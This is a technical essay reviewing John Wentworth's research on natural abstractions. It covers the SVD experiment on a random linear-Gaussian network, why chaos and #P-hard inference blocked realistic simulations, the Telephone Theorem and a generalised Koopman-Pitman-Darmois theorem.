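A mean can be misleading here, because a few enormous values may dominate it. Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that when many large random matrices multiply a vector in turn, the logarithm of the vector's length is approximately Gaussian. A quantity with a Gaussian logarithm has a mean above its typical value. Wentworth's network is much sparser than the matrices in the theorem, so the comparison is loose. Still, the typical variance in his network probably grows by less than a factor of two per step, and the boundary he had in mind could lie above 1/3.

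His published numbers allow another check, also not in the post. The covariance between two weighted sums cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the noise has variance 1, neighbourhoods of about 110 variables can produce a singular value of 7.5 × 10¹¹ only if their variables have an average variance of at least 7 billion (the geometric mean of the averages for neighbourhoods 1 and 3). Reaching 7 billion from 1 takes about 33 doublings, far fewer than one for each of the 200 steps, so typical growth may well be slower than mean growth. But 7 billion is also far more than weights with a variance of 1/3 would produce, because the mean variance would then increase by only about 1 per step, reaching a few hundred across the network.

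The network was probably on the strong side of the boundary. The largest singular value for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 is 4,900 times the second, which looks a lot like one giant component, though the ratio for neighbourhoods 1 and 3 is only 13. Wentworth showed no results for other variances, so his inference from a critical point to all other weights has little support. The steep fall in the singular values may be partly the boring kind of abstraction that he was trying to avoid.

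### Large covariances with little information

Very large variances cause a further problem. Wentworth defines a summary in terms of information, but his cut-off compares covariances, whose size is a poor measure of information.

For Gaussian variables, information depends on correlation, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. With many variables on each side, the right tool is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. It finds the weighted sum of the X variables and the weighted sum of the Y variables that have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019) gives the resulting formula for the mutual information, which in bits is

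I(X; Y) = −½ Σₖ log₂(1 − ρₖ²).

Covariance can be a badly misleading measure of how much information two neighbourhoods share. Suppose, as an invented example, that they share two independent links. In the first link, the variable on each side has a variance of 10⁶ and their covariance is 1,000, so the correlation is 0.001 and the link carries about 7 × 10⁻⁷ bits. In the second link, each variable has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so the correlation is 0.9 and the link carries about 1.2 bits. An SVD of the covariances returns the singular values 1,000 and 0.9, which makes the first link appear over a thousand times more important than the second.

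This would not matter if a computer could recognise exact zeros. *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2021) states that the number of nonzero canonical correlations equals the rank of the covariance matrix, so both methods would then give the same count. The methods differ once someone ignores small values. Wentworth's cut-off was 7,500 in the comparison of neighbourhoods 1 and 3, so it would exclude a link like the second one even though that link carries more than one bit of information. His count of three is therefore the number of links with large covariances, and other links could carry more information.

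Climate scientists had met the same problem when looking for related patterns in two sets of measurements. In *Regression-based methods for finding coupled patterns*, Tippett, DelSole and colleagues constructed a system with two independent links, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5. By the formula above, these carry 0.74 and 0.21 bits. The SVD ranks the weaker link first when the standard deviation of its variables is more than about 1.26 times that of the others.

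Their example also gives a reason to use covariance. Once the ratio of standard deviations passes 1.6, keeping only the weaker link gives a smaller total squared error, because that link involves much larger quantities. Someone who wants accurate predictions in the original units may reasonably prefer covariance. The choice may also matter little in practice. Tippett and colleagues used several such methods to predict seasonal rainfall in the Northeast of Brazil from a climate model, and the results were fairly similar. They suggested that the data contained only one or two meaningful patterns, which every method found. The same might be true of Wentworth's network, but its singular values span 15 orders of magnitude, so the methods could give very different results.

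### The wrong weights

The SVD can also give the wrong formula for a summary, even when it gives the right number of summary variables. In the miniature example, suppose the noise in X₁ has a variance of 9 and the noise in X₂ a variance of 1. The covariances between X and Y do not change, so the SVD still gives X₁ + X₂. But X₂ measures Z with much less noise, so it should get more weight. The best summary is X₁ + 9X₂, which carries 0.54 bits about Z, while X₁ + X₂ carries only 0.24 bits.

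The general rule for predicting Y from X is

E[Y | X] = Cov(Y, X) Cov(X)⁻¹ X,

for variables with mean zero. The correct weights are therefore the singular vectors multiplied by Cov(X)⁻¹, the inverse of the neighbourhood's own covariance matrix. Wentworth left out this step. Newman and Sardeshmukh (1995), in *A caveat concerning Singular Value Decomposition*, showed that the SVD reliably recovers the relationship between two sets of variables only in special cases. Either the transformation linking them must be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), or one of the two sets must consist of uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1. They tried the method on two atmospheric fields linked by a known equation. The patterns that it paired up did not obey the equation, even for the first pair, and later pairs were generally worse.

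This weakens the evidence from the 0.996 correlations. Wentworth decomposed a matrix equal to Cov(X) multiplied by another matrix describing how Y depends on X. If one direction in neighbourhood 1 has far larger variance than the others, it will dominate this product for almost any distant neighbourhood. The SVD would then return nearly the same first direction each time, even if neighbourhoods 2 and 3 held different information about neighbourhood 1. The same can happen for the second direction if its variance is also far above the rest. The match may still reflect similar information in neighbourhoods 2 and 3, but the published correlations are consistent with both explanations.

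CCA first rescales each neighbourhood so that its variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, then applies the SVD. The resulting singular values are the canonical correlations. Pyne, Joachimi and colleagues (2026) note in *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* that CCA maximises mutual information only for Gaussian data, a condition that Wentworth's data met exactly. In practice, rounding error is a difficulty because the rescaling magnifies the directions with the smallest variances, which the computer stores least accurately in a network whose variances reach the billions.

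### Would the neighbourhood alone have been enough?

A reader of *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked a question that bears on the same doubt: would principal component analysis (PCA) on neighbourhood 1 alone give the same summary as the SVD? PCA finds the directions in which a single set of variables varies most, so here it would use no information about distant variables.

The reader guessed that the results would be highly correlated. The first component would be something like the neighbourhood's average activity, and the next would be the difference between its top and bottom, after adjusting for the arbitrary signs of the weights. If so, the reader thought, much of the information needed for abstraction could come from inside the neighbourhood. This would be in tension with Wentworth's reasoning, in which noise outside the neighbourhood determines which details survive.

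Wentworth had been thinking about a similar question and largely agreed with the guess for large neighbourhoods. If many distant neighbourhoods all contain information about the summary of X, the variables carrying that information will vary together, so PCA on the whole collection should find it. A large enough neighbourhood has parts that are far from each other, so noise inside it wipes out most details before they reach the edge. Information that travels far within the neighbourhood will probably also travel far beyond it. On this account, PCA and the SVD agree because noise removes details in the same way inside and outside the neighbourhood.

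The reader accepted this but was mainly interested in small neighbourhoods, where PCA would probably mix the summary with internal activity that nobody outside can detect. If a variable with a large variance affected everything in a small neighbourhood but nothing beyond it, PCA would rank it first, while the SVD would ignore it. The reader suggested comparing how many dimensions each method needs, to see how much internal detail an abstraction discards. The reader also expected PCA to do worse on designed systems than on others, because engineers often keep noise low and remove redundancy, while the SVD might work equally well on both.

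Nobody in the discussion reported comparing the leading PCA directions with the SVD directions, although this would have been a useful control and needed only one more matrix decomposition. If they had matched as closely as the two sets of SVD directions matched each other, the 0.996 correlations would have been little evidence of anything specific to distant neighbourhoods.

### Learners and designed systems

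Wentworth did not train a learner on the network, so the experiment did not test convergence. He considered applying the same method to a trained machine learning model by computing the covariances between distant groups of its internal variables. The model would have to be close to linear, preferably with Gaussian variables, and deep enough for most groups to be far apart. He thought this could be a very powerful way to examine a model's internals, if anyone had a model that met these conditions.

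One reader had been planning a similar tool that doesn't need a linear model. A neural network is nearly linear for small changes around any one input, so its Jacobian at that input shows which internal variables respond together. Blocks of near-zero covariances would then indicate separate modules. Another reader wondered whether this would work in practice, since it directly tackles the #P-hard part of the problem. The discussion contains no results.

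The network was also random, so there was no known abstraction to compare the SVD's summary with. A small summary showed only that the system could be compressed. Wentworth could have added a known abstraction by letting one extra variable influence many others in two distant neighbourhoods, then checked whether the SVD recovered it with the right weights.

A reader raised the harder case of systems that pursue a goal. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so the covariance between indoor and outdoor temperature is close to zero, even though the heating depends heavily on the weather. Random weights would rarely produce this balance. The reader proposed adding it by choosing pairs of variables, one upstream of the other, and adjusting the weights around the first to hold the second near zero. With many such pairs, the network might contain "conspiracies"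 that a random one lacks. The reader also suggested studying networks whose structure repeats over time or space.

Wentworth expected an optimiser whose goal depends on some function of X to make information about that function available wherever it needs it. He also expected the goal itself to be a natural abstraction, because many variables in many places adjust to serve it. He had not worked out all the mathematics for this.

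In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (September 2021), Wentworth described the method as a working proof of concept for linear systems. He had hoped to extend it to somewhat more complex systems by treating them as approximately linear, and to use experiments on those systems to learn what the general theory should look like.

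## Why the method did not extend to realistic simulations

The linear-Gaussian network was easy to analyse because matrix operations replaced an enormous sum over possible noise values, and a covariance matrix replaced an enormous table of probabilities. Most simulations don't allow these shortcuts, and Wentworth explained in his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the sum and the table are both obstacles in realistic ones. He planned to get around them with linear approximations, but the plan failed because of chaos.

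### Adding up the noise

A program that calculates what one part of a system implies about a distant part has to account for every possible value of the noise between them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked Wentworth exactly which problem he meant. He said it was calculating the distribution of some variables in a Bayes net given others, with no restrictions on the net or the choice of variables.

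A small invented net shows what this involves. Every variable is 0 or 1, and two fair coins, N₁ and N₂, supply the noise. A is 1 if X or N₁ is 1, B is 1 if N₁ or N₂ is 1, and Y is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σ P(N₁) P(N₂) P(Y = 1 | X, N₁, N₂),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of the coins. Each combination has a probability of ¼, so it contributes either ¼ or nothing. If X is 1, three combinations make Y equal to 1, and the answer is 0.75. If X is 0, only the two combinations with N₁ = 1 do so, and the answer is 0.5.

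The calculation amounts to counting the combinations that make Y equal to 1. With 100 coins, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations are possible, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to check them all.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems in which the task is to count solutions and a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. In the corresponding NP problems, the task is only to decide whether a solution exists. Counting is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether a solution exists. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Calculating distributions in Bayes nets is #P-hard because any logical formula can be built into a net, as in the example, so a program that was fast on every net could also quickly count the solutions of every formula.

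### Hard networks and easy ones

A hardness result for Bayes nets in general doesn't show that any particular net is hard. Wentworth had made this point in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, writing that the problem might often be tractable in practice but would require approximations from the start.

The game of telephone is an easy case because one can predict what the third listener hears by going person by person. Carol is right with probability 0.82, so the third listener is right with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or 0.756. Each extra person adds one more short calculation. Adding up every combination of what Bob and Carol might have heard would also work, but it is much slower. There are four combinations with two people in between, and about 10¹⁵ with 50.

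The shortcut works because everything the next person learns comes through a single listener. In a two-dimensional network, the same sweep has to track every combination of states along a row. Wentworth's random network was about 220 variables across. If each variable had only two states, a row would have 2²²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁶.

Treewidth measures, roughly, how many variables such a sweep must track at once if it visits them in the best order. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) proves that no property of a graph other than low treewidth can guarantee fast exact calculation, under assumptions that most computer scientists consider plausible. The result covers planar graphs, the type Wentworth used to imitate physical space, even when every variable has just two states. So a layout like that of physical space is not enough to make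 the sum manageable.

However, the theorem shows only that every family of graphs with growing treewidth has some hard choice of interactions between the variables. Other choices on the same graphs can be easy. Wentworth's network was wide and planar, yet he could analyse it with ordinary matrix operations because its interactions were linear and its noise was Gaussian. Whether a realistic simulation is closer to the easy choices or the hard ones depends on its particular interactions, so it can't be determined from worst-case theorems.

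### Would an approximate answer do?

A reader of the September update proposed rewriting the problem as a logical formula and giving it to an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a formula. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) found that several popular kinds of approximation don't make counting easier in the worst case, including allowing a small absolute error or a percentage error that the program must never exceed. Allowing a percentage error that the program may occasionally exceed provably helps, provided the program can use a fast solver for NP problems. No known solver is fast on every formula, but modern ones work well on many that arise in practice.

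ApproxMC, the counter the reader suggested, can handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables. A finite-element model of 1,000 pieces has 6,000 starting positions and momenta, which would take 192,000 true-or-false variables at 32 bits each. The simulation steps would add more. A smaller model with less precise numbers might fit.

Precision would still be a problem, because a summary depends on which values of X lead to the same predictions. With estimates that may be off by 10%, the program could not distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.52, so it would sometimes group values that should be kept separate. Each run of the counter also gives only one number, so comparing two complete distributions could take an enormous number of runs.

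Another reader suggested estimating the mutual information between two parts of a neural network by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces artificial samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The generator would learn to produce activity in one part to match given activity in the other. But the reader noted that mutual information between continuous quantities is often infinite, for example when one determines the other exactly. Counting the dimensions the quantities share seemed too coarse an alternative.

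A trained generator avoids both the sum and the table, but its errors have no guaranteed bound. It would also be an awkward tool for testing convergence because it is itself a trained learner, so using it to determine the correct summary would mean comparing one learner's output with another's.

If X is the starting state, a simpler approximation is to fix it, draw the noise at random, run the simulation forward and record Y. After 10,000 runs, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.005, however wide the network is. This is a good way to check a summary already proposed. For a gas, one could compare many starting states with the same energy and see whether later measurements have the same distribution. But Wentworth needed a program that would find the summary, and random runs don't generate candidates to test.

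### Too many entries to store

Even with unlimited computing power, the result would be too large to store. Wentworth's example was a wooden chair. Suppose a program has to describe how the small patches of wood in one chunk depend on the patches in another. With ten patches in each chunk and ten possible states for each patch, each chunk has 10¹⁰ possible configurations. A full table needs one entry for every pair of configurations, or 10²⁰ in total. At eight bytes each, the entries would fill 800 million one-terabyte drives, and each additional patch would multiply the size by ten.

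The Bayes net itself can be far smaller because it records only direct influences. If each of 20 patches has two parents, the table for one patch has 10 × 10 × 10 entries, and the whole net has 20,000. But once a program sums over everything between two distant chunks, every patch in one may depend on every patch in the other, and the result no longer breaks up into small tables.

Linear-Gaussian systems avoid this problem too. Twenty means and 210 variances and covariances completely describe 20 Gaussian variables, so 230 numbers are enough instead of 10²⁰. No such shortcut is available in general when the distribution can have any shape.

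Wentworth couldn't avoid the problem by studying small systems, because abstraction is about systems with many variables. He argued that more efficient ways to represent abstractions must exist, since a human brain holds many of them without exponentially large storage. This is a good reason to expect compact approximations, but weaker evidence for compact exact summaries, because people's concepts may leave out information that would slightly improve their predictions.

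### How chaos defeats linear approximations

Wentworth expected his April method to work directly on systems with little noise and no chaos, which in practice meant systems with friction in most of their possible motions. For some chaotic systems, he hoped to examine small regions, approximate the behaviour in each as linear, and calculate something like a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories move apart. He planned to use the result to work out which information the system would lose.

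He considered chaos central to the project because he thought a natural abstraction consists of exactly the information that survives chaos, as with the gas in a box.

Wentworth argued informally that small regions do not reveal what information survives. The trajectory of a chaotic system eventually comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, though it never repeats exactly. Within a small box around that point, the trajectory and its neighbours look like nearly straight lines. The large loop that brings them back lies outside the box, so someone who examines only the box cannot tell whether the system is chaotic. They can measure how quickly trajectories separate inside it, but not what happens to them afterwards.

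An invented example, not from Wentworth's post, makes the argument exact. Two systems each double a number x at every step. In the first, x is a position on an endless line and becomes 2x. In the second, x is a position on a circle of circumference 1, so whole turns don't count and x becomes 2x mod 1. From 0.7, the first system moves to 1.4 and the second to 0.4. Both systems have a slope of 2 everywhere, so a linear approximation gives the same result at every point in both.

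Suppose x starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and an observer knows it to within one millionth. After 20 doublings, the error has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so it is about 1 in both systems. On the line, the range of possible values has grown by the same factor, so the prediction is as precise relative to that range as it was at the start. On the circle, the range is still 1, so the error covers all of it and the observer no longer knows anything about where x is.

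The starting points 0.3 and 0.3000005 show the difference. The system on the line takes them to about 314,572.8 and 314,573.3, which are practically the same on a scale of a million. The system on the circle takes them to 0.8 and about 0.32, which are almost on opposite sides of the circle.

A cell culture behaves like the line. A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts described a population of about 1,000 cells that doubles every hour and whose initial count is off by 1%. After ten hours, the error is more than ten times the original population but still only 1% of the current one.

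Wentworth's linear method can also rank the variables in the wrong order, which is worse than missing a piece of information. If a second number, y, stays the same at every step, then after 20 steps the Jacobian has singular values of about a million for x and 1 for y, whether x is on the line or the circle. Ranking by singular value therefore puts x far above y, but on the circle x is useless for prediction and the right summary is y alone.

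Friction loses information in the opposite way, by shrinking differences. If x halves at every step instead of doubling, a difference of 1 shrinks to about a millionth after 20 steps, and a little noise hides it. The Jacobian shows this loss correctly, as a singular value close to zero. A linear approximation can therefore detect loss from shrinking differences, but not from differences that grow until they wrap around.

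The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) draws a similar distinction between stretching, which makes uncertainty grow, and folding, which keeps the system within a limited region. Its example of stretching without folding is a rule that multiplies x by 1.1 at each step. Starting from 0.5, x grows forever, so the rule is unstable but not chaotic. According to *Chaos*, scientists often define chaos by a positive Lyapunov exponent, but some systems with a positive exponent accelerate off to infinity. The two doubling systems have the same exponent, so Wentworth could not have used it to tell them apart.

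His informal argument needs one correction, because chaos requires stretching as well as returning arbitrarily close to the start without repeating. A point that moves around the circle by the same irrational distance at each step returns this way, but an error of one millionth stays at one millionth forever. Stretching is the part that a small region does show.

Covering the whole space with small boxes and recording which boxes lead to which would reveal the folding, but the table would again be exponentially large. The finite-element model has 6,000 numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten would give 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

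Linear approximations still work over short periods. After ten steps on the circle, the error is only about a thousandth, and the observer can predict x well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evening weather forecasts are useful even though the weather is chaotic, and that some chaotic systems pass through regions where uncertainty temporarily shrinks. This was little help to Wentworth, because information at a distance is the information that remains after many steps.

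### The end of the quick experiments

Wentworth thought the fast way to make progress was to alternate between experiments and theory. But this required a method that worked at least roughly on the next, slightly harder system, and his only method was local linear approximation.

When that failed, he had no immediate way to continue with experiments or engineering. This did not entirely surprise him, but it happened sooner than he expected. He went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing", starting with the mathematics physicists use to describe chaotic systems such as gases.

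Adam Shai, a commenter on the update, pointed Wentworth to Jim Crutchfield's existing "calculi of emergence", which groups a system's possible pasts by what they imply about its future. The same grouping defines Wentworth's smallest summary, with the past as X and the future as Y, and it doesn't rely on linear approximation. Suppose an observer of the doubling circle records only which half x is in at each step. From a random start, the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Every past therefore implies the same future, and the method correctly puts all pasts in one group, keeping no information about them. For a simulation with thousands of variables, however, the number of possible pasts is again exponential, so the approach would need some further way to compress them.

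### Systems between linear and chaotic

Another commenter, David Reber, doubted that chaos was a good reason to give up on experiments. He first argued that chaos requires feedback, in which variables influence each other in a loop, while the April network was acyclic. On this view, the type of model Wentworth used could not produce the chaos he had run into.

The usual way to handle feedback is to unroll time, giving each variable a separate copy for every time step. Feedback between a heater and a room's temperature then becomes an arrow from the heater now to the temperature a moment later, and another from that temperature to the heater a moment after that. No arrow points backwards in time, so the graph has no cycles. Wentworth pictured the world as a causal network of this kind, in which the same pattern repeats. The doubling circle unrolls into a chain, x₀ → x₁ → x₂ and so on, with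 the same rule at every arrow, and it still loses information. The April network was free of chaos because it was linear.

Computer simulations normally advance in steps, which weakens one objection to unrolling. Some people object that physical time is continuous, and that the length of the step can affect which variables appear to influence which.

Reber also suggested an intermediate target, systems that are linear but have feedback. These would have been easy to try. Suppose X = 0.5Y + ε₁ and Y = 0.5X + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise. Substituting one equation into the other gives X = (ε₁ + 0.5ε₂)/0.75. For a large network with a matrix of weights B, the solution is

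x = (I − B)⁻¹ε,

where I is the identity matrix and ε is the list of noise terms. The same formula holds without feedback, so Wentworth could have calculated the covariances and applied his SVD much as before, as long as the feedback was weak enough for the system to settle. The results would have shown whether small summaries survive when distant parts influence each other in both directions. They would have revealed nothing about chaos, which linear systems cannot produce.

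Related work by Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, studies how to summarise a large network of causes as a smaller network of clusters. They note that existing methods for learning such summaries from data assume that neither network has feedback loops (cycles), which rules out many large models.

Reber's remaining objection was that many useful systems are not chaotic, so it was too strong to say that the methods "definitely" had to handle chaos. He added that the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth's main theoretical result from those months, doesn't depend on chaos either. Wentworth agreed that the theorem is much more general and explained that he had worked on chaos first. That explains the order of his work, but not why he passed over experiments such as the non-chaotic finite-element simulation he had suggested in April, which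 his linear method should have been able to handle. The September update reports no such run, and none of the three obstacles ruled one out.

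## Conserved quantities and exponential families as a way around the obstacles

With linear approximation ruled out, Wentworth turned to statistical mechanics, the physics of gases and other systems too chaotic to follow in detail. It uses conserved quantities, such as energy, and exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes his attempts to extend both tools beyond physics. He hoped conserved quantities would remove the need to add up the noise and exponential families would shrink the table of probabilities to a manageable size.

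### The Telephone Theorem

Early in the project, Wentworth found that information passes between two parts of a system without loss only if some quantity always has the same value in both. He nearly missed his main result by dropping this as a dead end, because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships and he wanted results about noisy systems. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that even a noisy system must eventually almost stop losing information.

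Let M₀ be the part of the system where the information starts, and let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be nested blankets around it. As in the game of telephone, mutual information with M₀ can never rise along the chain:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).

It cannot fall below zero either. A sequence that starts finite, never rises and is bounded below must approach a limit, so each step far enough along the chain loses almost nothing.

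Now suppose that one step loses exactly nothing. Someone who knows Mₙ never learns more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁. If the step loses nothing, the reverse is also true, so both blankets lead to the same beliefs about M₀:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of values that can occur together. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the distribution on the left and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) for the one on the right. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint, a quantity that one can compute from each of two parts of a system and that always takes the same value in both. It also contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀. According to the Telephone Theorem, constraints of this kind carry all the information that survives in the limit of a long chain.

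A variation on Ann's game shows the theorem at work. Ann now whispers two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Everyone in the line repeats the "clear" bit perfectly but flips the "noisy" bit one time in ten. After n steps the noisy bit is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which gives these amounts of information about Ann's message:

| Steps | Clear bit | Noisy bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
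| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.079 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

The total settles at one bit, and the constraint that carries it is simply that each person's clear bit equals the next person's.

A reader objected that information can also travel a long way in a single hop, as when someone sees a star. Wentworth replied that the light still crosses many layers of nearly empty space, and that it feels like one hop because each layer preserves the information almost perfectly.

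### Constraints that hold only in the limit

No step in a noisy chain has to preserve anything exactly. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of someone who cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new piece. Suppose every cut has an independent random error of about 1 mm. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, each typically off by about 3.2 mm. But the errors largely cancel in the average length, which changes by only about 0.02 mm in the next round. However long the process continues, the average typically stays within about 1 mm of the original length.

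The average is therefore a constraint that becomes exact only in the limit. Wentworth suspected that every such constraint is an average over many independent errors, but he had no proof.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) turned Wentworth's rough argument into a formal proof in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his work. They warned in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, that the phrase "deterministic constraint" is easy to misread. The probability that fₙ(Mₙ) exactly equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) may be zero at every step, even though the two grow ever closer. This happens in Ann's game. After ten steps, the best estimate of the probability that her noisy bit was 1 is either 0.554 or 0.446, and after eleven it is either 0.543 or 0.457, so the two distributions never match, although the clear bit matches exactly.

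Wentworth's original post had a section on this loophole, but his September summary left it out and described the surviving quantities as exactly equal. A program that searched for exact equalities would miss the average length of the strings. Searching for approximate equalities requires a tolerance, which brings back the problem of choosing a cut-off.

### Solving equations instead of adding up noise

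The theorem appealed to Wentworth mainly because finding a constraint does not require integrating over the noise. A constraint holds for every possible combination of noise values, so their probabilities don't matter, and a single mismatch rules out a proposed constraint.

The doubling circle from the previous section shows the advantage. There x becomes 2x mod 1 at each step while y stays the same, and the linear method wrongly ranked x above y. Suppose a program looks instead for a continuous function F(x, y) that has the same value before and after a step. F = y qualifies, but the only functions of x alone that qualify are constants, because such a function must have the same value at x, x/2, x/4 and so on, and by continuity that is its value at 0. The program therefore finds y, the right summary, using only the rule for one step, without having to simulate twenty chaotic steps.

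A constraint is also compact because a program needs to store only the two functions that compute it, such as "take the average of these strings", instead of a probability for every combination of lengths.

Wentworth acknowledged that solving for constraints is not easy in general, though much easier than high-dimensional integration. The theorem's proof shows that a constraint exists by constructing one, but the fₙ it constructs is the full distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), which was infeasible to compute. The method would help only if a function that was easier to compute, like energy or an average, carried the same information. A commenter who found the theorem close to a tautology made a similar point and had no idea how to find such functions in general.

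The commenter also noticed that in the theorem, M₀ stays fixed while the blankets being summarised get further away. The goal of abstraction is to summarise something nearby and use the summary to predict things far away. This difference matters little when a quantity stays exactly constant, since one can compute it at either end, but it matters more for constraints that become accurate only far along the chain.

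### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

A program that had found the right summary of a chunk would still have to store the distribution of the chunk's details given that summary. Wentworth spent about two months generalising an older theorem that limits the shapes this distribution can take.

The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is about estimating unknown parameters from independent samples of the same distribution. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million measurements, one needs only two numbers, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in the data that bears on the parameters. For some other distributions, such as the Cauchy, a sufficient statistic has to grow with the number of measurements.

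According to the theorem, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means it has the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp[f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(Xᵢ)] × Πᵢ h(Xᵢ).

Here X is the data, Θ the unknown parameters, and Z(Θ) a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The functions in g are called features, and the summary is their total over all the data. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the features are x and x², and f(Θ) consists of μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The data and the parameters interact only through the product of f(Θ) and the summary.

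Variables in a physical system are neither independent nor identically distributed, so this version was too narrow for Wentworth. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) he extended it to Bayes nets. Suppose that D numbers summarise everything the variables in a net reveal about Θ. Then

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp[f(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ, pa(Xᵢ))] × Π P(Xᵢ | pa(Xᵢ), Θ₀) × Π* P(Xᵢ | pa(Xᵢ), Θ),

where pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ and Θ₀ is any fixed reference value of the parameters. The sum Σ and the product Π cover the ordinary variables. Each feature gᵢ depends only on one variable and its parents, so it is local. The last product, Π*, covers a set E of exceptions, which may depend on Θ in any way at all.

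An invented example shows why the theorem has to allow exceptions. A hundred thermometers measure the same temperature with normally distributed errors of known size, and one faulty thermometer has errors from a Cauchy distribution. Two numbers, the sum of the hundred good readings and the faulty reading, are enough to summarise all 101. Because the summary includes the faulty reading separately, that reading need not follow the exponential form.

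The proof starts by taking the logarithm of P(X | Θ)/P(X | Θ₀), which turns a product over variables into a sum. If D numbers determine this sum, then small changes in the data can change it in at most D independent directions. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* takes the next step from a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, in which Wentworth picks at most D variables whose effects span all of those directions. These variables and their neighbours are the exceptions. Every other variable can change the sum only in the directions already spanned, so it must take the exponential form.

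### How much the exceptions allow

If every variable's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents) contains at most k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a network of 50,000 variables with k = 10 and D = 3, that is fewer than 300 exceptions, or 0.6% of the variables. With D = 100, the limit rises to a fifth of the network.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for small chunks. The first neighbourhood in Wentworth's April experiment had 109 variables and a summary of about three dimensions. Even if each variable's blanket had just six members, k²D would be 108, so nearly the whole neighbourhood could consist of exceptions. The true number could be much lower than this upper bound, but the theorem does not show that it is.

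Readers pointed out two conditions that the post had left unstated. One reader asked what "dimension" means, since a sufficiently strange function can pack any number of real numbers into one, for example by interleaving their digits. The theorem has to exclude such functions, and the proof does so by relying on derivatives. The second condition is that the parameters must not affect which data values are possible. For example, if measurements are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest measurement is a complete summary, but the distribution is not an exponential family. This condition matters for conserved quantities because they also restrict what is possible, as when a gas with a given energy can never reach a state with a different energy.

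A later post, *KPD is a weak obstruction*, constructs models of data that are not independent and identically distributed but still have sufficient statistics.

### The conjecture and the algorithm

Wentworth's conjecture combined the two theorems. Given the summaries, he expected the details of far-apart chunks to follow an exponential family whose features are the conserved quantities from the Telephone Theorem. In symbols, with X for the low-level variables and S for the summary,

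P(X | S) = (1/Z(S)) × P(X) × exp[λ(S) · Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ, pa(Xᵢ))],

possibly with a few exceptions. The features fᵢ are local, and λ(S) is a short list of numbers that depends only on the summary.

Statistical mechanics already works this way. The probability of finding a small part of a gas in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The feature is energy, whose total is conserved, and its multiplier λ is −1/kT. Physicists normally use this form to make predictions far ahead in time, and Wentworth wanted to extend it to predictions far away in any direction.

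Distributions of this form also have the greatest possible entropy, or uncertainty, for given averages of their features. Suppose all you know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5. The distribution with the greatest entropy is then P(k) = exp(0.37k)/Z. Each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it, and the probabilities range from 5% for a one to 35% for a six. The conjecture is, in effect, that you can learn only a few averages about a chunk of the world from distant parts of it.

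If the conjecture had been correct, a program could have computed natural abstractions from a simulation in the form of a Bayes net. It would first look for local features whose totals stay constant from one blanket to the next, then calculate the multipliers λ that match each value of those totals. It would output the features as the system's natural abstractions, which researchers could compare with human concepts or the inside of a neural network.

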